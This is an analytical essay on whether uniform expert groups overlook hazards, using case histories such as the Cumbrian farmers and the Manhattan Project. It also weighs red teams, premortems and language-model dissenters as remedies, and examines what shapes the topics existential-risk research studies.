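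They rarely said any of this in public. Many had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and some thought it pointless to argue with experts. An official who asked for objections at a public meeting might have concluded that there were none.

Wynne's account comes mostly from interviews with one side of a bitter dispute. Nisbet agrees with him about the early mistakes, but relies on Wynne's research for much of the evidence about what the farmers thought. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of the book that contains the study, called its general results "hardly surprising" but did not dispute that the scientists had ignored the farmers' advice about the experiment.

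This is the strongest of the four cases for uniformity as a cause, but only of the harm done by official advice. The scientists' lack of experience in hill farming directly explains the mistakes, and the farmers objected to the fenced plots before the experiment failed. Nobody stood to gain from a failed experiment, so incentives are not an obvious alternative explanation. Haste and bureaucratic habit probably contributed, but a farmer with some authority over the design could have prevented the error. The farmers' advantage came from doing the work, and can be explained without the epistemic advantage that standpoint theorists attribute to marginalised positions.

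Later cooperation gives some support to this reading. In 1997 scientists discussed alternatives to the restrictions with farmers and other interested groups, such as giving the sheep a slow-release dose of Prussian blue, a pigment that stops the gut from absorbing caesium. The participants ruled out many options as too costly, impractical or bad for the image of hill lamb. This kept the government from adopting further unworkable schemes, but it left the restrictions in place. They ended only after a new assessment found that even people who ate a lot of the lamb would receive a radiation dose well below the level that usually causes concern.

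### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build a nuclear weapon. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight attendees, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. All eight were male physicists. If uniform groups overlook dangers, this one might easily have overlooked the possibility that its bomb would destroy the world.

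Early in the Manhattan Project, somebody raised the risk that a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Teller spread the worry, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024) in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction might never stop. Bethe later said in an interview quoted by Nautilus, "I didn't believe it from the first minute."

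Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a 1946 report, the year after the first test. Hot air also loses energy as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away. Where they were uncertain, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei react very easily. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses always exceed the gains. The narrowest margin they found was a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could produce in enough air. They still thought further work was highly desirable, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

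They gave no probability of disaster. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped if the odds had been worse than three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure.

The group was not uniform in every way. Wiescher (2023) notes in *From Atmospheric to Stellar Fire* that Teller was one of a generation of young Jewish physicists who had left Germany in the 1930s, and Bethe was also an émigré. But it is difficult to see how being a refugee, rather than knowing nuclear physics, would help anyone think of nitrogen fusion. The hazard lay within the group's own field, where six toxicologists or eight physicists may do very well, whereas rainwater cisterns lay outside it. It also helped that Teller liked to speculate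 and Bethe liked to find the flaw, though their training was very similar.

One success doesn't show that such groups are reliable, even in their own field. In 1954 weapons designers at Los Alamos expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, to release as much energy as about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released the equivalent of 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout harmed people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

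### What collections of failures leave out

People who know an outcome tend to think they could have predicted it. This hindsight bias affects investigators as well as witnesses. The Fukushima commission had ten members, including a seismologist, a chemist, two doctors, two lawyers, a journalist and a local resident. Its success in identifying what the industry's insiders had missed is no evidence that a similarly varied group would have foreseen the accident, because the commission held its 900 hours of hearings after the accident had happened.

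Dated documents are the best protection against hindsight bias. Rajan's paper and TEPCO's calculation both existed before the disasters. The ecologists' claim that they warned the government about the peat is weaker evidence, because Wynne reports only what they told him later. The ecologists may be right, but people often remember their past doubts as firmer than they were.

Even a warning recorded before the event is weaker evidence than it seems that outsiders see risks experts miss. Suppose fifty commentators each independently have a 5% chance of predicting a crash in any given year, regardless of the state of the economy. The chance that at least one of them predicts a crash in the year it happens is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An investigator will therefore almost always find an outsider who predicted it, even if none of the commentators knows anything. To learn whether outsiders see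 more, the investigator would also have to count their false alarms. One came from Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist but not a nuclear specialist, who worried in 1946 that an underwater atomic test might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Books about ignored warnings don't mention him because he was wrong, though he is the kind of outsider they would cite had he been right.

Studying only failures can also make uniformity look like a cause when it isn't. Suppose there are 800 uniform expert groups and 200 mixed ones, and 10% of each kind miss a serious hazard. Uniform groups would account for 80 of the 100 failures, so someone who studied only the failures might blame uniformity although it made no difference. Even if mixed groups failed at twice the rate of uniform ones, 80 of the 120 failures would still come from uniform groups.

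To avoid this mistake, a researcher needs to know about uniform groups that succeeded and mixed groups that failed. Both are hard to find. When a group spots a hazard and prevents the harm, usually nobody writes a book about it. The Berkeley physicists are an exception because the bomb became famous. The Challenger launch is an example of a mixed group failing, since Esser's study of it found every condition for groupthink except homogeneity. The IMF could be another, since its staff were mixed by nationality and uniform only in training.

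The study of medical recalls was better in this respect because it compared boards with and without women among companies that had all found a defect. Financial crises and nuclear meltdowns are too few and too different from one another for such a comparison. Case histories can still show how a shared trait might hide a hazard, as the clay-soil model did in Cumbria, but not how often this happens.

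The table applies the four tests to each case. Cumbria has two rows because different people understood the two hazards. The Berkeley physicists have no row because they did not miss the hazard in their case.

| Missed or neglected hazard | Knowable? | Shared trait? | Outside witness? | No simpler cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis (IMF) | Yes | Yes, training in macroeconomics | Yes, outside analysts and finance specialists | No, staff feared for their careers and deferred to large governments |
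| Tsunami at Fukushima | Yes | Doubtful for nationality, plausible for the industry's inner circle | Yes, but insiders also knew | No, the company had captured its regulator |
| Coronavirus pandemic (UK) | Yes as a type | Partly, reliance on one influenza plan | Partly, countries with recent outbreaks | No, responsibilities were confused and influenza was a reasonable bet |
| Lasting caesium in Cumbrian peat | Probably | Yes, reliance on research into lowland clay | Uncertain, ecologists' later recollections | Uncertain |
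| Harm from official advice to Cumbrian farmers | Yes | Yes, no experience of hill farming | Yes, the farmers | Mostly, though haste and bureaucracy contributed |

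## Can red teams, devil's advocates and premortems replace a diverse membership?

A procedure can make a uniform group use more of what its members already know, but it usually can't supply knowledge that they all lack. Using existing knowledge better would still help a good deal, because insiders had seen the danger in several of the failures above. TEPCO's engineers had calculated the height of the tsunami, and some IMF staff kept their doubts quiet to protect their careers. Procedures are also quicker and cheaper than recruiting different people, and the British inquiry into Covid-19 recommended red teams.

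### One safety plan, three procedures

Suppose five chemists write a safety plan for moving liquid nitrogen from a basement store to the fourth floor. Liquid nitrogen boils off into a gas that displaces oxygen, and a person who breathes too little oxygen can pass out without warning. Under the plan, the flasks travel alone in the goods lift, and the store has an oxygen alarm. The plan has three faults:

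- Night porters call the same lift from the floors in between, so one of them could step in beside a flask. None of the chemists has noticed this.
- The alarm often goes off for no reason, so people silence it. The most junior chemist once mentioned this, and the others dismissed her as fussy.
- People sometimes work in the store alone at night, with nobody there to get help. All five chemists know this, but they give it little weight because a second person would cost money.

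A devil's advocate is a member assigned to argue against the favoured view, whatever that member believes. The leader picks one of the five and gives him time to study the plan. The advocate then lists its assumptions and attacks them at a meeting, and his colleagues have to answer him or change the plan. If he asks what happens when nobody responds to the alarm, the group gets a second chance to consider a warning it dismissed. He may also argue that the danger of working alone outweighs the cost of a second person. But he is unlikely to mention the porters, because he knows no more about them than the others do.

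In a premortem, a team assumes its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method. Klein (2003), in *The Pre‐Mortem*, suggests setting aside about an hour for a team that already knows the plan. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, it typically runs like this:

1. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
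2. Each member writes down every possible reason, including any that politeness would normally rule out.
3. Members take turns to read out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the list is complete.
4. The manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The junior chemist can now write "everyone ignored the alarm" without seeming to complain about her colleagues, because she is answering the leader's question. A premortem is therefore useful for doubts that people have kept to themselves or that others have dismissed. Imagining a colleague unconscious on the floor of the store may also make the team take night work more seriously, but probably nobody will list the porters.

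To set up a red team, the head of department would choose people who did not write the plan, show them the documents and the building, and ask them to make the plan fail. They might set off the alarm one evening to see whether anyone comes, or follow a flask up to the fourth floor at night. They would report to the head of department, who would make the chemists answer each finding. A red team that investigates in person can discover things none of its members knew, such as what the porters do with the lift. A red team of chemists from the laboratory next door who only read the plan in an office would probably miss that too.

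### Assigned and sincere dissent

Researchers have compared devil's advocacy with a similar technique, dialectical inquiry, in which somebody also presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. They usually measure both against an expert's recommendation that nobody challenges. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the unchallenged recommendation, but that dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage. In a paper on the two techniques in face-to-face and online groups, Valacich and Schwenk describe the earlier research more favourably, as showing that both improve group performance.

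These comparisons support having some criticism over having none, but they don't show that an assigned critic is as good as a colleague who really disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment on that question by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and saw what appeared to be the arguments of three other people. Two agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some conditions the third argued for a high award, either because that was his real opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same in both cases, so only the participant's belief about his sincerity differed.

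Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Nemeth and her colleagues had found in an earlier comparison of this kind that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view, while a sincere dissenter led them to consider other possibilities.

The advocate may have failed because nobody knew what he believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate. One argued for a position he was known to hold, another argued against his known position, and the third had not revealed his position. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates, including the one who believed what he was saying.

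Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that a person who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that even a mistaken challenge to a unanimous majority makes others freer to speak. So if the laboratory's junior chemist still believes the alarm is useless, the leader should ask her to make the case instead of assigning it to a colleague. But if all five sincerely agree, the leader has to choose between an assigned critic and someone from outside.

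### What premortems change

Advocates of premortems often wrongly claim that imagining a failure has already happened makes people 30% better at explaining it. The figure comes from an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. If the chemists list thirteen reasons instead of ten, the extra three could be the most important on the list or worthless. Collins points out that Klein misreported the finding in a 2007 article as a 30% increase in "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

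Later studies mostly measured confidence. In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for handling an H1N1 influenza outbreak, using one of five methods. Those who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott got a similar result in *Premortem* (2020), with 53 students and a plan for responding to a computer security breach. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in groups made no significant difference.

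People tend to be overconfident about plans, so a loss of confidence is often an improvement. But nobody in these experiments carried out the plan, so the results can't show whose confidence was more accurate. A method that made people doubt every plan equally would produce the same drop. In the H1N1 study, confidence also rose most in the premortem group once the students had thought of solutions. That is reasonable if they had found the main dangers. But if the chemists fix the alarm and hire a second person for the night shift, they may end up more confident than before in a plan that still puts porters at risk.

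The best evidence that premortems find hazards comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, described by Collins. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Senior academics scored the lists without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding "black swans", which here meant dangers that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise.

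This supports the use of procedures, because the same kinds of people found more when they used a different method, but the study was small, with at most 25 teams. The participants also knew their field well, and engineers today may know about faults that surprised their predecessors. The experiment therefore shows that a premortem can help experts recall and combine what they know, but not that it helps with dangers outside their field.

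A premortem can also direct attention away from a team's own mistakes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with a total of 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding. But they also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about personal goals, so teams may behave differently. Still, a leader should check that the chemists' list includes people silencing the alarm, as well as power cuts and faulty flasks.

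### Language models as dissenters

Several researchers have tried using a language model as the critic, since it has no career to risk. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an early test in groups whose members had unequal power. Each participant worked both with and without a model that produced counterarguments, so the researchers could compare how safe and satisfied people felt. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposed a system that presents a member's private objection as the model's own opinion.

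In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and their instructions led the seniors and the junior to prefer different options. In one condition, the model posted its own counterarguments every eight messages. In the other, juniors could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted without saying where they came from. The table gives the juniors' average ratings.

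| Juniors' ratings | No model | Model's own counterarguments | Model also relays juniors' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was meant to protect juniors, but they felt less safe with it than with no model. Interviews suggest this was because seniors dismissed the model's contributions, so juniors watched the group pass over their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it". When the model gave only its own arguments, juniors were happier with the discussion, partly because they no longer seemed to be the only ones who disagreed. Final decisions, however, were largely the same in every condition. With only 24 juniors, the exact ratings are uncertain, but the seniors' behaviour is familiar. The junior chemist's point about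 the alarm would have reached her laboratory colleagues anonymously, and they would have dismissed it again.

Other experiments measured whether groups reached the right answer in a "hidden profile", a task in which each member has some facts that the others lack, and the group can find the best option only by combining them. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three do such a task, in which they chose the best of three job candidates. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate when agreement came too quickly. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a model and 32.6% of those without one.

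That is a large gain, but it is unclear how much of it came from the model's dissent, since nobody tested the devil's advocate messages without the summaries and prompts. The measure also counted only unanimous groups, and groups with a model were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from helping members settle on one answer, which a hazard panel shouldn't want for its own sake.

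Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran a larger experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. In some groups, a human or a language model led the discussion, encouraged everyone to speak and kept track of the arguments. Groups shared more information when the model led, but neither the human nor the model significantly improved the final decision.

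Córdova and colleagues gave each member facts that favoured a different candidate, so the members had a reason to disagree from the start. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city. This more closely resembles a uniform panel with a shared blind spot, and better discussion was not enough to correct the error. The two experiments also used different models, and a newer one might have done better in the city task, but the human facilitators failed as well.

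In both experiments the model managed the discussion without any facts of its own about the options, so neither tested what may be its greatest advantage, its training on far more documents than any panel could read. If the chemists asked a model to criticise their plan, its reply might well include the risk that someone could get into the lift on another floor. The reply would not mention that the porters do so every night unless somebody had supplied that fact. If every laboratory relies on the same model, they will all overlook the risks it leaves out.

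### A red team that was wrong

In 1976 the CIA allowed panels of outsiders to compete with its own analysts, using the same secret evidence about Soviet forces. Two panels dealt with technical questions about air defence and missile accuracy. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the panel on Soviet aims, which is the one people usually mean by "Team B". His panel accused the CIA's analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did, and argued that those leaders were seeking superiority.

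Questioning that assumption was a proper job for a red team, but the panel greatly overestimated Soviet capabilities. It expected the Soviet air force to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. When the panel found no evidence of a new system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway.

Dissent was heard in this case, but the choice of dissenters was a problem. According to the panel's own report, its members were known for taking a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the official consensus did. They came from outside the CIA but shared a similar outlook, so they were likely to err in the same direction. A later internal review found that the CIA's own estimates from this period had also been too high, so the red team was pushing the analysts further towards an error they were already making. The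 selection of a red team's members largely determines the direction of its criticism. A second panel with a milder view of the Soviet Union would at least have shown how much the conclusions depended on that selection.

### Dissent that nobody acted on

Israeli military intelligence has twice failed to use good warnings. Before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, its senior analysts were convinced that Egypt would not start a war until it had better aircraft and missiles. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior officer, wrote that Egyptian exercises near the Suez Canal might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass his papers on. After the war, military intelligence created a small unit to argue against prevailing assessments. The unit can send its papers straight to the head of intelligence, so middle-ranking officers cannot block them.

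Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Israeli media later reported that the head of the devil's-advocate unit had written warnings in the weeks before the attack challenging the belief that Hamas did not want a war. The New York Times reported that an analyst had also warned, in July, that a Hamas training exercise matched an attack plan Israel had already obtained, and that a colonel had dismissed her scenario as imaginary. Some of the young women soldiers who watched the border on camera said their superiors had ignored their reports of unusual activity.

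If these accounts are right, the people in charge heard the dissent and dismissed it. The reform after 1973 let warnings reach the top, but it couldn't make anyone there believe them. As in the other case histories, hindsight is a problem, because a unit whose job is to object will also have warned of many attacks that never came.

That also makes its warnings easy to discount. Suppose, using invented numbers, that official assessments are wrong 5% of the time, and the unit objects to all the wrong ones but also to 80% of the right ones. An objection then raises the chance that an assessment is wrong from 5% to only about 6%. If an ordinary analyst objects to half of the wrong assessments and 5% of the right ones, her objection raises the chance to about 34%. A commander learns almost nothing from the unit's disagreement alone, so he has to judge its arguments on their merits. This may also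 partly explain why Nemeth's sincere dissenters had more effect than assigned ones.

### What a procedure cannot add

In the earlier example, five reviewers with the same training all missed the same 20% of hazards and each noticed 87.5% of the rest, while an outsider noticed half of all hazards, whatever their kind. Now suppose that people keep some of what they notice to themselves, and that a good procedure raises the share they mention from 20% to 80%. If everyone notices and speaks up independently, and the panel acts on every warning, it misses the following shares of hazards:

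| Panel | Members mention 20% of what they notice | Members mention 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 51% | 20% |
| Four specialists and one outsider | 51% | 12% |

The procedure greatly helps the five specialists. But however freely they speak, they can't get below 20%, because none of them has noticed the remaining hazards. Replacing one of them with an outsider helps only if the panel's members speak up.

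Defenders of procedures can fairly reply that an organisation may put outsiders on the red team and leave its permanent staff as they are, and for many organisations this is the practical answer. The chemists don't need a porter in their group if one will walk the route with them for an afternoon. But then the red team works because its members are diverse, so it uses diversity rather than replacing it. Somebody also has to think of inviting a porter, and the chemists have no reason to if they have never wondered who else uses the lift. They would do better to invite someone from each group that works in the building than to guess which hazards they have missed and look for experts on those.

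A red team also usually arrives when the plan is nearly finished. It can point out that the lift is dangerous, but by then the department may have paid for a basement store. A porter involved from the start might have suggested keeping the nitrogen on the fourth floor.

Recruiting varied members without asking them to object can fail just as badly. In a study by Phlegar and colleagues, three-person teams did worse than guessing when only the newcomer had the key information. Many Cumbrian farmers said nothing in public even though they knew the official advice was wrong. If a porter joins the safety team but the chemists do all the talking, the plan may not change. A premortem would at least give the porter a turn to speak, and requiring the team to answer every point in writing would make his warning harder to ignore. The danger of working alone at night is different because everyone already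 knows about it. It will remain until someone who controls the budget pays for a second person.

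## Has the make-up of existential-risk research shaped which catastrophes it studies?

Probably, but the researchers' disciplines, early interests and funders seem to have mattered more than their gender or nationality. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued for such an influence while working at two of the field's own institutes, in Oxford and Cambridge. Their argument has three premises:

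1. The field relies mainly on one approach, which few people outside it share.
2. That approach builds contested values into the field's definitions and methods.
3. Those definitions and methods affect which dangers researchers study and which remedies they favour.

They conclude that the field should bring in people with different values and training, and put its policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

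### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant approach techno-utopian and say it rests on three beliefs. The first, transhumanism, is that exploring ways of living beyond present human biology has value. The second, total utilitarianism, is that we should seek the greatest total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. The third, strong longtermism, is that in some situations we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very long run.

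They cite two surveys as evidence that the approach is unusual. In one, 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The other, from 2007, covered 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them male. As evidence that the approach dominates the field, they point to its best-known books and to two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which together had 1,046 citations by May 2021, compared with 24 for a 2018 paper with an alternative framework.

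None of this shows how many existential-risk researchers hold the three beliefs. The surveys covered other people, and a researcher can cite Bostrom for a definition while rejecting his ethics.

The second premise has better support. Bostrom's definition covers human extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable future development". He counts a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology as such a loss, so if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new inventions, that would be an existential catastrophe by his definition. Later authors refer more neutrally to humanity's "potential", but somebody still has to decide which futures fulfil it. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction, so they object mainly to the other outcomes in the definitions.

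Cremer and Kemp's best example of an effect on proposed remedies compares AI with biology. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord treats AI as the greatest existential risk of the next century but recommends research on making it safe rather than delaying or stopping it. The field is often more willing to restrict dangerous biological research. Cremer and Kemp suggest that this is because the techno-utopian future requires AI but not experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Another possible explanation is that banning a few kinds of experiment is easier than halting AI, but they say they have seen no convincing argument for it.

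They concede that being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong. But they argue that relying on one approach is risky because nobody knows which moral theory is right or how a catastrophe would unfold. They also cite Hong and Page to claim that diversity improves accuracy more than individual ability does, but Hong and Page's model doesn't support such a general claim.

### When do values change the ranking?

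People can rank the same two dangers differently because they disagree about ethics or because they disagree about probabilities. Suppose some disaster has a 10% chance of killing a billion people this century, after which humanity recovers. For extinction from AI, take the forecasting tournament's median estimates, 3% from AI specialists and 0.38% from superforecasters. The table shows the expected loss of life if eight billion people are alive now and a trillion more would live later unless humanity died out. (The figures for the disaster and for future people are invented.)

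| Danger | Counting only people alive now | Also counting future people |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, at 3% | 240 million | 30 billion |
| Extinction from AI, at 0.38% | 30 million | 3.8 billion |
| The other disaster | 100 million | 100 million |

Someone who accepts the specialists' estimate should put AI first even if future people don't count at all, so they don't need longtermist ethics to reach that priority. Longtermist ethics could explain why someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate gives priority to AI, because on that estimate AI should come first only if future people count.

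The last column also depends on the assumption that the other disaster has no effect on the very long run. Cremer and Kemp reject such neat distinctions between existential and merely global catastrophes because nobody understands societies well enough to make them. If the disaster had even a 5% chance of later causing extinction, the loss in the last column would rise to about 5.1 billion, more than the loss from AI at the superforecasters' estimate. A technical decision about what counts as an indirect effect can therefore change the ranking as much as a moral belief can.

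### Replies from inside the field

About twenty people reviewed the paper before it came out. Cremer reports that some of them denied that a techno-utopian approach existed, or that it was dominant, in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, a movement many existential-risk researchers belong to. One reader of the published paper agreed that most authors held some version of these beliefs, but thought that most modern work on longtermism did not depend on them. The reader had also regularly seen people in the community propose stopping or regulating AI development.

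This reply has some force, because a researcher who studies how to contain an engineered virus needs to believe only that mass death is bad. When Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished the paper as a book chapter, they added a summary that still describes the field as "currently dominated" by the approach.

Another reader argued that an unrepresentative field can be good. If one group cares unusually about the distant future, it can concentrate on extinction while others concentrate on health, poverty or pollution, and each group does better by its own standards than if everyone spread their efforts evenly. A critic answered that this works less well when the field's proposals affect everybody. Bostrom, for instance, has discussed worldwide surveillance as a protection against very dangerous technologies, and everyone would have to live under it. The reader replied that a small research field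 cannot impose such a policy, because governments also hear from many other groups.

That may be true of surveillance, but it doesn't settle which hazards get studied. Specialisation leaves a gap unless somebody else is studying the dangers that the field neglects.

Another objection was that the paper ignored how hard it is to include future generations in democratic decisions. An assembly that perfectly represented everyone alive would still contain nobody born after 2100, and its members might give too little weight to a danger that mainly threatened their descendants.

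### Who pays for the research?

The field depends on a small number of rich donors. Cremer and Kemp added up the grants of Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By 1 December 2021, it had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. AI therefore received about 59% of the total across these three categories, although not all of that money went to existential risk. The shares may have changed since.

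Donors can influence research without rejecting any proposals. According to Cremer's post, senior scholars said privately that criticising central figures might lose them their funding, and some tried to stop the paper from being published. Several funders replied under the post that they would not hold such criticism against anyone. One wrote that whoever had said otherwise did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The funders may well have meant this, but researchers who wrongly fear a funder will still avoid certain subjects.

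Open Philanthropy later funded a review of the field, co-written by Kemp, that criticises the field's emphasis on AI and its lack of diversity. But this one grant doesn't show how many other critical projects researchers never proposed.

### What the field publishes

That review, *The state of global catastrophic risk research* by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), is the best evidence on which dangers the field studies. In July 2024 they searched a large database for documents that used the phrases "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". The second usually means the risk of a disaster that kills a significant fraction of humanity. They grouped the documents by how many references they shared and discarded groups on unrelated subjects, which left 1,105 documents in ten groups.

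About a quarter of each year's publications focused on AI, with climate change a close second. Nuclear war had no cluster of its own, and there was surprisingly little on ecosystem collapse. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60% of the publications. Judging by first names, about 75% of the authors were men, and none of the ten most prolific was a woman.

The method missed relevant work that didn't use either phrase. Many AI safety researchers also publish on online forums that the database doesn't cover, so the true share for AI may be higher. The figure for climate change may overstate the field's interest in the subject, because many of the documents mention catastrophic risk only in passing, and just two in the climate cluster examined what an existential risk from climate change would be.

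### Why these topics?

The cluster with the largest share of men, about 85%, was on global resilience and food security, which includes research on how to feed people if a disaster blocks out sunlight. Pandemics and biotechnology came closest to having equal numbers of men and women. If gender determined the choice of topics, the clusters with the most men should instead be those closest to the techno-utopian approach. The simplest explanation is that each topic attracts people from particular disciplines, which have their own gender balance.

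Events can also change the field's topics faster than recruitment can. In 2020 the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number on every other topic fell or stayed the same. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had switched to Covid-19. They do not report whether authors in poorer countries choose different hazards, so the effect of nationality remains unknown.

Shared ethics probably had some influence. Many early researchers had direct connections to transhumanism, and many were particularly interested in advanced AI. The field's founding texts share many references with the AI cluster, but also with the climate cluster. It is also hard to tell whether the founders studied AI because of their ethics or because it interested them.

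Divisions between disciplines explain more of the gaps. Nuclear war and ecosystem collapse had large research communities long before anyone used the term "existential risk", and those communities mostly work and publish separately from existential-risk researchers. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the United Nations' digital library in which 69% of mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war. So the lack of a nuclear cluster doesn't mean the world has overlooked nuclear war, though it may mean that few people study how a nuclear war would interact with the field's other subjects.

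A different group of experts can produce a different list of risks. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) describes a report that names five of the biggest: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. Johan Rockström, who co-wrote the report, directs a leading climate institute in Potsdam. The list includes biodiversity loss, which existential-risk researchers rarely study, but it omits natural pandemics and mentions AI only in connection with the military. This fits the idea that researchers' training affects which hazards they select, though the report may also have had a different purpose and audience.

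Money and research topics are clearly connected, but donors and researchers can influence each other. A donor may persuade researchers to study AI, or researchers may persuade a donor that AI is dangerous. AI's share of Open Philanthropy's grants was more than twice its share of publications. This is weak evidence of how strongly donors influence what researchers study, because AI research may cost more, or much of it may appear outside journals.

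Finally, some dangers are less likely than others. Jehn and colleagues think asteroids get little attention partly because a catastrophic impact is very unlikely in the near future. Spending equally on every hazard would ignore such differences.

### How much weight should climate change get?

Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Others reach a low estimate for climate change by listing its likely harms, such as heatwaves, floods and failed harvests, and asking whether together they could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp object that this overlooks how one disaster can cause another. A failed harvest might start a war, for example, which might stop governments from containing an epidemic. They would ask how much climate change raises the overall chance of extinction, given everything else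 that might be going wrong.

They also think the usual question favours speculative dangers. Climate scientists have enough data to rule out many simple ways in which warming might kill everyone. Nobody can yet do the same for an AI system that doesn't exist, so an account of how it might kill everyone can seem more complete.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, take the argument further and call for more research on the worst outcomes of climate change. *Climate Endgame* stresses that estimates of warming have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes, though unlikely, are more likely than a bell curve would suggest. As an illustration, a bell curve centred on 3°C with a standard deviation of 0.75°C gives warming of more than 6°C a chance of about 1 in 30,000, while a fat-tailed curve might give it a chance of 1 in 100. An average estimate hides that difference. *Climate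 Endgame* also cites the role of climate change in past mass extinctions and the collapse of earlier societies. In the University of Cambridge's press release, *Climate change* (2022), Kemp called it "naive risk-management at best" to ignore the worst cases.

Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie disagreed in a letter to the same journal. They argued that climate researchers already rely heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions, so extreme outcomes have had plenty of attention. The dispute is partly about what counts as studying a catastrophe. Researchers may assume very high emissions and estimate the effect on wheat yields without examining whether governments would survive the resulting famine.

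Indirect effects make climate change more dangerous, but not necessarily a higher priority than AI. AI could also cause disasters indirectly, for example by weakening computer security or increasing tension between countries. Researchers who count indirect effects for one danger have to count them for the other, and the ranking may stay the same.

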